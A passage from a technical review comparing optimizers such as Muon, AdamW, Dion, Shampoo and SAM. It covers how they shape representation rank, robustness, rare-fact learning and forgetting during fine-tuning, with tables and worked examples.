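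Experiments with Dion, a relative of Muon, provide good evidence that updates with more directions produce activations with more directions. Like Muon, Dion gives the directions in an update equal strength, but it limits the update to a chosen fraction of the available directions. With the rest of the method unchanged, the hard-rank exponent for rare tokens fell from 0.88 when that fraction was a half to 0.67 at a quarter, 0.48 at an eighth and 0.40 at a sixteenth, slightly below AdamW's.

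The rank also depends on where one measures it. In the larger model at its usual width, the hard rank just before the feed-forward nonlinearity was 28 with AdamW and 165 with Muon. Just after the nonlinearity, it was 547 with AdamW and 864 with Muon. A nonlinearity can create directions by itself. If a single number $x$ feeds two neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the outputs vary in two directions although the input varies in only one. A high rank after the nonlinearity therefore needn't mean that the layer received that many separate pieces of information.

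### Equal loss, different spectra

Muon also reached a lower loss than AdamW in these runs, so its higher rank might have come from being further along in training. To test this, Jha and Reagen trained AdamW for 12,000 steps, until its perplexity roughly matched that of Dion trained for 6,000 steps with one-sixteenth of the directions. At the greatest width, the two perplexities were 28.3 and 29.2.

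The spectra still differed. Over all tokens, the hard-rank exponent was 0.50 for Dion and 0.03 for AdamW, whose wider layers no longer had systematically higher hard ranks. AdamW's exponent had been 0.29 after 6,000 steps, so longer training moved it further from Dion's. Jha and Reagen conclude that equal loss doesn't imply equal spectra.

This comparison is with low-rank Dion, though, not Muon. AdamW never matched Muon's perplexity, which was 26.2 at the largest width. The AdamW models were also trained on twice as much text as the Dion models, so the comparison matches them on loss but not on training length.

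In the same runs, higher rank did not always accompany better perplexity, which is evidence against treating rank as a measure of quality. In AdamW's widest model, the hard rank for rare tokens fell from 394 at step 4,000 to 246 at step 12,000, yet the longer run ended with a much better perplexity than the shorter one. In the 350-million-parameter comparison, Dion with half of the directions had a higher hard rank after the nonlinearity than Muon (989 against 864) but a slightly worse perplexity.

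### Robustness and transfer

Ruan and colleagues link the better transfer of Muon's features to higher effective rank. They link Muon's robustness to corrupted inputs to a wider margin between the right answer and the other answers.

They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet: ResNet-18, a convolutional network, for 100 epochs and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, for 300. For each optimizer, they searched a wide grid of learning rates, plus weight decay for ViT-S, and chose the settings with the best validation accuracy. They then trained three networks at those settings. For the language models, they searched learning rates in a similar way and chose by validation perplexity, but they did only one run per optimizer for GPT-2 Medium, the larger model.

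The corrupted images had 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The corrupted text had typing errors. Lower perplexity is better.

| Measurement | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on corrupted images | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on car models after transfer | 44.8% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
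| ViT-S, average effective rank | 1.86 | 3.39 | 6.88 |
| GPT-2, perplexity on text with typos | 39.7 | – | 37.9 |
| GPT-2, average effective rank | 11.12 | – | 16.00 |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity on text with typos | 33.6 | – | 31.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, average effective rank | 28.34 | – | 29.67 |

Muon did best in every row, but effective rank doesn't explain the pattern well. On ViT-S, SGD had nearly twice Adam's effective rank, yet it did worse on corrupted images and on three of the four transfer tasks. From GPT-2 to GPT-2 Medium, Muon's advantage in rank shrank from 44% to 5%, while its advantage on misspelled text stayed at about 5%. Ruan and colleagues gave each optimizer the same training budget rather than training to the same final loss, so some of Muon's advantage may come from learning the original task better.

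The ViT-S ranks are suspiciously low for a network that distinguishes 1,000 classes. One likely reason is that Ruan and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract the average activation. Suppose the activations vary equally in 100 directions but also share a constant component. The effective rank is 2.2 if that component makes up 90% of the squared length, 4.1 at 80% and 7.3 at 70%, which are close to the values for Adam, SGD and Muon. Subtracting the average would give a rank of 100 in all three cases. The outlier channels that Adam creates in language models are nearly constant, so they could lower Adam's rank in this way. Jha and Reagen subtract the average, so their measurements don't have this problem.

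To measure margins, Ruan and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the model's final scores, then subtracted the highest wrong score from the correct one. At the last layer of ViT-S, where they used the model's own output layer instead of a probe, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. On GPT-2 Medium, the averages over layers were nearly the same, at −3.04 for Muon and −3.07 for Adam. Margins also depend on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the margin without changing any prediction. Ruan and colleagues describe the test inputs as corrupted in one part of the paper and clean in another, so it is unclear whether the margins directly show robustness.

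*How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* compares Adam and Muon on ModelNet40, a dataset of three-dimensional objects, using networks with geometric symmetries built in. Here too, the networks trained with Muon had higher effective ranks, both in their weights and in their representations. Muon also gave better results than Adam with every architecture tested.

### Groups and classes in a one-layer model

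Ruan and colleagues also proved that Muon leads to a higher effective rank in a simple classification problem. The classes come in $m$ groups of $n$; for example, beagles and golden retrievers are both in the dog group. Each input has one feature of strength $a$ for its group and one of strength $b$ for its class, with $a\le b$. The classifier is linear and its weights start at zero. The optimizers take infinitely small steps without momentum, so Adam reduces to sign descent.

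The classifier's scores then have two parts, one that separates the groups and one that separates the classes within a group. Let $\rho$ be the strength with which the classifier carries the group part, divided by its strength for the class part. The proof shows that this ratio stays fixed throughout training for two of the optimizers:

$$\rho_{\text{Muon}}=\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}},\qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}}=1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

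Adam's ratio is always larger than Muon's. Every class in a group contributes to the group feature, and Adam's coordinate-by-coordinate scaling lets those contributions add up more than Muon's scaling does. Gradient descent also has a larger ratio than Muon until the loss becomes extremely small.

With ten groups of eight classes and $a=b=1$, the ratio is 3 for Muon and 9 for Adam. Both networks use 79 directions, nine to separate the groups and 70 to separate classes within a group. But Adam's variance is so concentrated in the nine group directions that its effective rank is 14.5, compared with 46.5 for Muon. The proof also shows that Muon has the larger average margin when both networks reach the same loss.

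In this example, Muon triples the effective rank only by making the group part and the class part more equal in strength. The two parts are perpendicular in both networks, so Muon doesn't move features apart, and it doesn't learn any additional ones.

More equal strengths could still help a researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder. The class part makes up 46% of the squared length of the scores with Muon and 9% with Adam. A dictionary with entries only for groups would therefore reconstruct 91% of the squared length in the Adam network, and training would only weakly favor adding entries for classes such as beagles and golden retrievers.

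### Rare associations

The group feature dominates partly because more examples contribute to it. Individual facts also differ in frequency. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn the rare ones under each optimizer.

They treat parts of a transformer as lookup tables. If a direction $s_i$ stands for "the capital of France" and $o_i$ for "Paris", the matrix

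$$W=\sum_i o_is_i^\top$$

turns each question into its answer, provided that the question directions are perpendicular and of length one. Early in training, the gradient contains each of these associations with a strength that depends on how often it occurs. Muon sets the strengths to one, so rare and common facts grow at the same rate.

Adam's behavior depends on the axes. If the two directions in the first section's two-by-two example stood for a common fact and a rarer one, sign descent would update only the common fact in the original axes but both facts equally in the rotated axes. Wang and colleagues proved a general version for a single step from zero. Adam learns all facts equally well with some sets of perpendicular directions, but with others it learns at least one fact much less well than the best-learned one.

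Gradient descent always favors common facts in this model. If 200 of 1,000 facts account for 80% of the data, each of them is 16 times as common as each of the other 800. A single gradient descent step large enough to give the common facts a probability of 90% leaves the rare ones at about 0.2%. A Muon step of the right size brings both groups to nearly 90%.

To test this in a transformer, Wang and colleagues generated questions about the birthdays, employers and other details of more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. A 160-million-parameter model learned the facts about the most frequent people almost perfectly whether it was trained with Muon, Adam or SGD. For rare people, Muon did clearly better than Adam, and Adam did better than SGD. Muon's advantage over Adam shrank as the frequencies became more equal, which supports the explanation.

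They also found that almost all of Muon's improvement over Adam came from using it for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry content (the value and output matrices). On ordinary web text, the validation loss was 3.92 with Adam everywhere and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the feed-forward, value and output matrices gave 3.59, while using it only for the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, gave 3.89. Earlier research had identified the first group as the matrices that store facts.

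Across ten random seeds, weight matrices trained with Muon had flatter spectra than those trained with Adam. The layers' activations may not have flatter spectra, however, because they also depend on the layers' inputs.

The results on rare people suggest that a Muon model may represent more features than an Adam model of the same size. A language model has far fewer dimensions than facts, so the extra features may have to overlap. The theory can't show how much the features would overlap, because it assumes at least as many dimensions as facts.

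### Lower rank and less forgetting

Pascanu and colleagues found that Shampoo lowers the rank, even though it is closely related to Muon, which raises it. They consider the lower rank an advantage.

Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer on three tasks in a row. Each task used the same images of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. SGD, AdamW and Shampoo started from identical weights in each of ten repetitions, and each had its own tuned settings. Training on a task stopped when test accuracy on that task was best. The Shampoo networks ended with the highest average accuracy over all three tasks, which the researchers attribute to less forgetting of the earlier ones. In the networks with 100 hidden neurons, Shampoo's activations also had the lowest effective rank.

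Pascanu and colleagues' explanation is that SGD and AdamW update each weight as though the others were fixed, so several weights may correct the same error, overshoot, and have to move back. They think this back-and-forth pushes the representation into directions the task doesn't need. Shampoo accounts for correlations between weights, so it should overshoot less. The more compact representation would leave other directions free, and learning a later task would then disturb less of what the network has already learned. They present this as an intuition, and the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, Shampoo may have needed fewer steps per task, which could itself reduce forgetting.

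In a second experiment, a network learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through each pair's data. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, even at lower learning rates, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. The representations of different digits also overlapped less with Shampoo than with Adam, as measured by cosine similarity. Lower rank in the first experiment went along with less overlap between classes in the second, but Pascanu and colleagues didn't report both measurements for the same network.

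These results don't contradict the ones for Muon, because almost everything about the settings differs. Shampoo differs from Muon in practice because it accumulates correlations, and none of these studies ran both optimizers on the same task. Recognizing ten digits takes few directions, so any others may well be unnecessary. But predicting internet text involves a huge number of rare words and facts, and a network that uses few directions may miss some of them.

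The two groups also need representations for different purposes. Ruan and colleagues freeze their image networks before applying them to new tasks, so it helps if the networks already have many directions to use. Pascanu and colleagues keep training their networks on each new task, and unused directions leave room to learn it.

### Rank and crowding

A representation's features are easier to separate when they overlap less. Spreading the representation over more directions could reduce overlap by giving the same features more room, but the network could also use those directions to represent more features, packed as tightly as before.

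Rank can't show whether a network has superposition. In the tiny networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, two equally common features with an axis each have no superposition and give a soft and hard rank of exactly 2. Five equally common features in a pentagon have a great deal of superposition but give the same ranks, because the pentagon spreads variance evenly over the plane.

Elhage and colleagues proposed a measure that does tell them apart, called feature dimensionality. It is roughly the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. If all the feature directions $w_j$ have length one, it is

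$$D_i=\frac{1}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes the feature itself. A feature with its own axis scores 1, each of two opposite features scores 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon scores 2/5.

The next table applies the formula to equally strong features in random directions.

| Features | Directions used | Effective rank | Average feature dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.09 |
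| 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 0.09 |

Suppose the first row describes a network trained with Adam. If using Muon instead produces the second row, each feature has about twice as much room, and reading one picks up less interference from the rest. If it produces the third row, the effective rank also doubles, but each feature is as crowded as before and there are twice as many to identify. In the one-layer model, rank can also rise because the features become more equal in strength while their number and directions stay the same. The evidence on rare facts somewhat favors the third row, but it comes from testing what models can answer, not from counting their features.

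Cosine similarity between classes, which Pascanu and colleagues measured, is a poor measure of whether features share a direction. In the one-layer example with ten groups of eight classes, the scores for two classes in the same group have a cosine similarity of 0.90 with Adam and 0.47 with Muon, although the group and class parts are perpendicular with both optimizers. The classes look similar because they share a strong feature, not because two features share a direction.

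Measuring feature dimensionality in a language model requires estimating the feature directions with sparse autoencoders. The researcher chooses the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, so the number of entries in one dictionary is weak evidence of how many features the model has. A fair comparison would train several dictionaries of different sizes on each of two models with the same loss, one trained with Adam and one with Muon, keep only the features that recur across dictionaries, and compare their number and average dimensionality. It should also record which features are active at the same time, because overlap does little harm between features that never occur together.

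The dictionaries' reconstruction scores would be a poor proxy for interpretability. A single direction can reconstruct at most 70% of the variance when the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, but only 25% when the four shares are equal. A dictionary of a given size could therefore score worse on a Muon model just because the spectrum is flatter, even if the model's features were less crowded and easier to understand.

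## Forgetting in fine-tuning under different optimizers, from 2022

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller dataset, such as solved math problems. It usually makes the model better at the new task but worse at some of what it could do before, and researchers call this loss forgetting. Because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones, the conjecture about distance is now that an optimizer that stays close to the pretrained weights should cause less forgetting. Most studies measure forgetting by the loss on text like the pretraining data, which shows how well the model still performs but not which of its features survived.

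### Distance and curvature

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, split forgetting into two factors. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$. After long pretraining, the gradient of the pretraining loss $L$ is close to zero, so for small changes

$$L(w+\Delta)-L(w)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta=\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa .$$

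$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of $\Delta$. Moving twice as far in the same direction causes four times as much forgetting, but moving twice as far in a direction with a quarter of the curvature causes the same amount of forgetting.

The two-weight linear model from the section on implicit bias shows how much the direction of a weight change can affect forgetting. Suppose the model is already pretrained and must raise its score by 1 on a new example with features (2, 1). Gradient descent changes the weights by (0.4, 0.2) and sign descent by (1/3, 1/3), as they did when they started from zero, so gradient descent's change is slightly shorter. If the model had previously learned an example with features (1, −1), gradient descent shifts that example's score by 0.2 and sign descent leaves it unchanged. If the old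 example had features (1, −2), gradient descent leaves its score unchanged and sign descent shifts it by −1/3. Which optimizer forgets more therefore depends on the old data, even though each optimizer moves the weights the same distance in both cases.

### One layer that SGD moves too far

*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) compared SGD with AdamW for fine-tuning pretrained image models. AdamW often gave much higher accuracy on two modern designs, vision transformers and ConvNeXt, while the differences on older ResNet models were generally smaller. In one comparison, accuracy was 71.9% with SGD and 76.0% with AdamW. The large gaps tended to occur when the embedding layer, the first layer of the network, had much larger gradients than the other layers.

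If the gradients in the embedding layer stay 20 times as large as those in the other layers, SGD with a single learning rate moves that layer's weights 20 times as far. AdamW rescales the update for each weight, so it moves all the weights by similar amounts. Lowering SGD's learning rate would protect the embedding layer, but the other layers would then learn very slowly.

To test whether the large gradients caused the problem, the experimenters froze the embedding layer at its pretrained values and trained the rest with SGD. This removed most of SGD's disadvantage. The layer holds only 0.7% of the weights in a base-sized vision transformer, so freezing it should have made little difference if the large gradients were not the cause.

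These results measure accuracy on the new task, not forgetting, but they show that one small layer can change a lot without adding much to the total distance. SGD also had an advantage when the new data resembled the pretraining data. For models pretrained on the ImageNet-21k image collection and fine-tuned on the animal dataset Living-17, ordinary SGD typically did better than both AdamW and SGD with a frozen embedding layer.

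### When fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel

If fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, the lazy-training theory described earlier may apply with the pretrained weights in place of random ones. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this and derived a version of the neural tangent kernel for sign descent, which approximates Adam early in training. Under sign descent, training on an example $x'$ changes the output for another input $x$ in proportion to

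$$K_{\text{sign}}(x,x')=\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_w f(w_0,x')\bigr),$$

where $w_0$ now stands for the pretrained weights.

Unlike the ordinary kernel, the sign kernel is not symmetric. If the gradient is (3, 0.1) for $x$ and (0.1, 1) for $x'$, the ordinary kernel gives a similarity of 0.4 in both directions. The sign kernel gives 3.1 for the effect of training on $x'$ on the output for $x$, but only 1.1 for the reverse. The output for $x'$ barely depends on the first weight, but sign descent on $x'$ still moves that weight by a full step.

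Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. For a film review, for instance, the model had to choose between "great" and "terrible". They counted a task as showing kernel behavior if it passed three tests:

- A classifier that used only the kernel had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
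- The tangent-line approximation had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The kernel itself had to change little during fine-tuning.

Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently. On a sentiment task with 16 examples per class, the sign kernel and Adam fine-tuning both reached 88.3% accuracy. On a task of sorting questions by type, the two versions of the sign kernel reached 58.1% and 22.7%, while Adam fine-tuning reached 79.6%.

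Malladi and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the prompts. For the question-sorting task, the prompt was just a colon, which gave the model little information about the task. They proved that a very wide model shows kernel behavior if the prompt makes the new task a special case of the pretraining task, because the model then needs only a small adjustment. Removing the prompts widened the gap between the kernel and SGD fine-tuning to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been only three.

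The learning rate also matters. The kernel could solve a news classification task, but fine-tuning with Adam didn't follow the kernel on that task, probably because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large.

This partly supports the idea that a fine-tuned model is the pretrained model plus a combination of features it already had. But the approximation can pass the second test while missing half of the improvement, and learning from a few dozen examples requires much less change than learning from the 100,000 that developers may use to teach a model math. Malladi and colleagues also didn't measure forgetting. Adam and SGD performed within four percentage points of each other in these experiments, so tasks simple enough for the kernel approximation to work may not be a good way to find differences between optimizers.

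### Using Muon on Adam's models

Most openly available models were pretrained with Adam or a similar optimizer. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) asked whether switching to Muon for fine-tuning causes problems. They pretrained two 561-million-parameter models on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam, and tuned them to reach similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned each model with both optimizers on Wikipedia text. The perplexities below are relative to the pretrained model's, and lower is better.

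| Fine-tuning | Muon-pretrained | Adam-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| All weights, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When all the weights were trainable, each model did best with the optimizer used to pretrain it. The best learning rate was also lower after a switch of optimizer, which suggests that large steps did more damage.

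LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduced the mismatch. It freezes each pretrained matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small correction,

$$W=W_0+sBA,$$

where $s$ is a constant, $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and $r=8$, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The correction can use at most eight directions, which limits how Muon can alter a matrix that Adam shaped.

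Qu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with Adam, on 100,000 math examples and tested how much commonsense reasoning it had forgotten. Before fine-tuning, it answered 63.5% of the commonsense questions correctly. The last column gives the cosine distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, divided by Adam's distance with the same method (LoRA or full fine-tuning), so its values can't be compared between the two methods.

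| Fine-tuning | Math accuracy | Commonsense accuracy afterwards | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, Adam | 61.7% | 56.8% | 1 |
| All weights, Muon | 57.4% | 55.4% | 5.6 |
| All weights, more exact Muon | 57.9% | 54.1% | 7.4 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6% | 57.7% | 1 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6% | 56.9% | 0.69 |
| LoRA, more exact Muon | 59.2% | 56.4% | 0.82 |

Cosine distance makes these differences look larger than straight-line distance does, because it grows with the square of straight-line distance when changes are small and mostly turn the weight vector. In straight-line distance, Muon moved all the weights 2.4 times as far as Adam on the math task, and the more exact version moved them 2.7 times as far. Squaring those ratios gives values close to the 5.6 and 7.4 in the table.

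Muon moved farther than Adam, and the formula for forgetting contains squared distance, so at equal curvature Muon should have caused over five times as much forgetting. But it lost 8.1 points of commonsense accuracy, while Adam lost 6.7. Accuracy and loss are different scales, but the gap is so small that Muon's extra movement was probably mostly in directions that mattered little for these questions.

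With LoRA, how far the weights move doesn't predict which optimizer forgets more. Muon moved the weights 17% less than Adam in straight-line distance but lost 6.6 points, compared with 5.8 for Adam. The 0.8-point difference in forgetting is small, and Qu and colleagues averaged only three runs.

The distances also varied by task. When Qu and colleagues trained all the weights on code, Muon's cosine distance was 5.9 to 6.9 times Adam's. On general instructions, which they evaluated with commonsense questions, it was 0.65 to 0.75 times Adam's, and the two optimizers performed about equally well. They take this as a sign that mismatch and movement go together, but the learning rates may explain part of the pattern. Qu and colleagues chose the best rate for each task, and Muon's was five times Adam's on math and code but 2.5 times on general instructions. They measured forgetting only after math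 training, so we don't know whether Muon also forgot less on general instructions, where it moved the weights less.

### Matching the optimizer to the model

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing the range of results each method produced. A single fine-tuned model can be misleading, because a lower learning rate usually reduces both learning and forgetting. They therefore ran each method at many learning rates, saved several checkpoints from each run, and measured each checkpoint's loss on the new task and on the pretraining text. The checkpoints that no other checkpoint from the same method beat on both losses form that method's learning–forgetting frontier.

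Liu and colleagues pretrained the small GPT-2 model once with AdamW and once with Muon, then fine-tuned both versions on math, code and general instructions. In all six cases, fine-tuning with the same optimizer used for pretraining gave the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. Models fine-tuned with SGD also learned the new tasks reasonably well, but they forgot far more than models fine-tuned with the other optimizers at the same level of learning. Liu and colleagues didn't report how far each optimizer moved the weights, so this doesn't show whether SGD caused more forgetting because it moved them further or in worse directions.

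LoRA did worse than training all the weights with the matched optimizer. For every LoRA checkpoint, a fully fine-tuned one had forgotten less and learned at least as much. This seems to contradict Qu and colleagues, who found less forgetting with LoRA, and the earlier finding that LoRA "learns less and forgets less". That earlier finding came from using only the learning rate that was best for learning, and Liu and colleagues got the same result when they did this. Full fine-tuning with a lower rate could also learn less and forget less, and it did so more efficiently than LoRA. On Llama 2-7B, full fine-tuning with AdamW also had the best tradeoff between learning and forgetting, but Liu and colleagues had no Muon-pretrained model of that size to test the reverse case.

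Their explanation starts from the inputs to each layer. They approximate forgetting in a layer with weight change $\Delta W$ by

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\|\Delta W x\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the layer's input on pretraining text. Fine-tuning then causes little forgetting if it hardly changes the layer's outputs on the old data, however far the weights move.

In their GPT-2 models, layer inputs were sparser with AdamW than with Muon, meaning that fewer coordinates held most of the input's magnitude. An optimizer that limits the change to each weight changes the outputs less when inputs are sparse. If no weight moves by more than 0.01 and an input of length 1 is spread evenly over 100 coordinates, each coordinate is 0.1 and an output can change by up to 0.1. If the same length is concentrated in one coordinate, an output can change by at most 0.01. Muon instead limits the largest singular value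 of the update, which allows the same total change in the outputs for both inputs. Adam's updates should therefore disturb an Adam-trained model less than a Muon-trained one.

Liu and colleagues proved that matching the optimizer is close to optimal under these conditions, but the proof assumes that each optimizer shapes activations as they observed, and it ignores constant factors. Their measure of sparsity, on which lower scores mean sparser activations, may also partly reflect the outlier channels that Adam creates. The score for 1,280 normally distributed coordinates is about 0.80. Making one coordinate 100 times the typical size lowers it to about 0.30, although the other 1,279 are no sparser. An experiment with an Adam variant that prevents outlier channels, such as OrthoAdam, could test whether the advantage of matching depends on them.

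Matching the optimizer also doesn't guarantee the best final model. Before fine-tuning, the Muon model had a much lower loss on the math data than the AdamW model (3.20 versus 3.51). After each was fine-tuned with its own optimizer, Muon's frontier was slightly worse than AdamW's on math, slightly better on code and clearly better on general instructions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models trained with Muon memorize examples before fully learning their patterns. They trained models on a mixture of ordinary text and text with its tokens shuffled, which a model can only memorize. Given 128 tokens of context, the Muon model correctly completed the next eight tokens for 12.2% of the shuffled sequences and 44.8% of the ordinary ones. The figures were 7.0% and 49.8% for the AdamW model and 1.3% and 60.3% for the SGD model. These models had very different training losses, so the comparison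 doesn't show how much each would memorize at equal loss.

### How pretraining data reverses the comparison

Li, Gai and colleagues showed in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (November 2026) that the amount of pretraining data can change which optimizer produces the better model for fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 30 million to 600 million parameters on up to 154 billion tokens, then did about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on four datasets. Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. After fine-tuning, the Muon models had better frontiers when pretrained on little data, but the AdamW models had better ones once the amount of data was large enough.

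The table gives the number of pretraining tokens per parameter at which AdamW overtook Muon. For comparison, the usual estimate is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget.

| Model size | Instructions (Alpaca) | Math (GSM8K) | Music (MusicPile) | Math (StackMathQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
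| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that larger models reach the crossover at fewer tokens per parameter. In total tokens, though, the crossover doesn't consistently move earlier. On StackMathQA, it falls between 4 and 10 billion tokens at every model size, and on Alpaca it rises from about 5 billion to 12 billion. Developers train current language models on far more data. Watts and colleagues, for example, used a one-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. But the 600-million-parameter models in the table were trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, so applying the reversal to models of practical size is still an extrapolation.

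To check whether the fine-tuning optimizer was responsible, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 60-million-parameter models on GSM8K with both AdamW and Muon. After 1.2 billion pretraining tokens, the Muon-pretrained model had the better frontier with either fine-tuning optimizer. From 19.2 billion tokens onward, the AdamW-pretrained model fine-tuned with AdamW beat the Muon-pretrained model fine-tuned with either optimizer. The reversal therefore comes from pretraining rather than from a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers.

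Li and colleagues' experiment confirms only half of the consistency result. AdamW was the better optimizer for fine-tuning AdamW-pretrained models at every data budget, as Liu and colleagues and Qu and colleagues had found. For Muon-pretrained models, neither optimizer was consistently better, whereas the other two groups had found an advantage for Muon. All three groups' results therefore support the advice to fine-tune AdamW-pretrained models with AdamW. Support for fine-tuning Muon-pretrained models with Muon is weaker, although Li and colleagues tested only one dataset and one small model size.

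The reversal also means that the transfer advantage Ruan and colleagues reported for Muon language models may not hold for models trained longer. Li and colleagues consider that advantage consistent with their own results at small data budgets. The reversal doesn't affect Ruan and colleagues' experiments with frozen image networks, which can't forget because their weights don't change.

"Forgetting" here means the pretraining loss after fine-tuning, not how much that loss rose. A model that goes from 3.0 to 3.3 therefore counts as forgetting less than one that goes from 3.2 to 3.4, even though its loss rose more. Muon's lead at small budgets may come partly from its lower starting loss. Forgetting is commonly reduced by mixing in some pretraining text or penalizing changes to important weights. On some datasets, these methods delayed the point at which AdamW overtook Muon, but with one exception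 at the largest budget, AdamW still led at large budgets.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal with the margin-to-spread ratio. This ratio is the correct next token's score minus the average score of the wrong ones, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong ones' scores. If the correct token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 5. With a standard deviation of 4, the ratio falls to 2.5, and a small disturbance is more likely to push a wrong token into first place. In the trained language models, Muon had the higher ratio at small data budgets and AdamW at large ones.

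They also proved that a similar reversal occurs in a simple memory model after one step, but the proof compares Muon with gradient descent instead of AdamW. When they replaced gradient descent with sign descent, sign descent's ratio rose relative to Muon's but didn't exceed it at any budget they tried. The theory therefore explains the direction of the trend better than it explains AdamW's eventual lead.

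### Flatter pretrained models

Pretraining can also reduce later forgetting by lowering the curvature around the pretrained weights. Watts and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Before each step, SAM temporarily moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. The optimizer computes its gradient there and applies the resulting step to the original weights. This favors flat valleys in the loss. Moving 0.05 from the bottom of a valley raises the loss by 0.00125 if the curvature is 1 and by 0.125 if it is 100.

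Watts and colleagues pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens using AdamW, with and without SAM, and fine-tuned them on code. At the same fine-tuning loss, pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 in the model pretrained without SAM and 0.1 in the model pretrained with it. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining data. It also remained when they compared checkpoints with equal pretraining loss, so SAM didn't help merely by slowing training down.

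Simpler changes to AdamW's learning rate had similar effects. Raising the peak rate reduced later forgetting even when it worsened the pretraining loss, and so did shortening the final decay period. This complicates comparisons between optimizers, because a difference in forgetting may come from their learning rates. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing the best frontiers over several pretraining learning rates, and the reversal remained.

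SAM calculates the gradient twice per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only near the end of pretraining. They took OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with one billion parameters, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens with or without SAM. The SAM version started with a slightly lower benchmark average (42.9 compared with 43.2), but later lost 22% to 35% less performance after fine-tuning on two math datasets and one instruction dataset. Watts and colleagues don't know why SAM didn't reduce forgetting on music data.

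In October 2026, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues adapted the method to Muon in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*. Their version, SOMA, reuses the gradient from the previous step to choose the temporary move, so a whole run needs only one more gradient computation than ordinary Muon. They tested it for forgetting and for damage from 4-bit quantization on nanoGPT and the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Both are far smaller than OLMo-2-1B, so it is still unclear how useful SOMA is for large models trained with Muon.

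### When distance predicts forgetting

Distance predicts forgetting best when the optimizer, model and dataset stay the same and only the learning rate changes. A higher rate then usually moves the weights further and causes more forgetting, though the relationship isn't exact. Watts and colleagues computed $\frac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$ for their fine-tuned models and compared it with the actual rise in loss. The two were close at low fine-tuning rates, but at high rates the formula usually overestimated forgetting. It was also less accurate for models pretrained on more data, which are closest to current practice.

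The distance the weights move is much less reliable for comparing optimizers on the same model. Muon moved Llama 2-7B's weights further than Adam did and caused more forgetting when all the weights were trainable, but with LoRA it moved them less and still caused slightly more forgetting. A comparison like this needs the curvature in the direction each optimizer took, or at least the change in each layer's outputs on pretraining text. The second takes less compute to measure because it doesn't require second derivatives.

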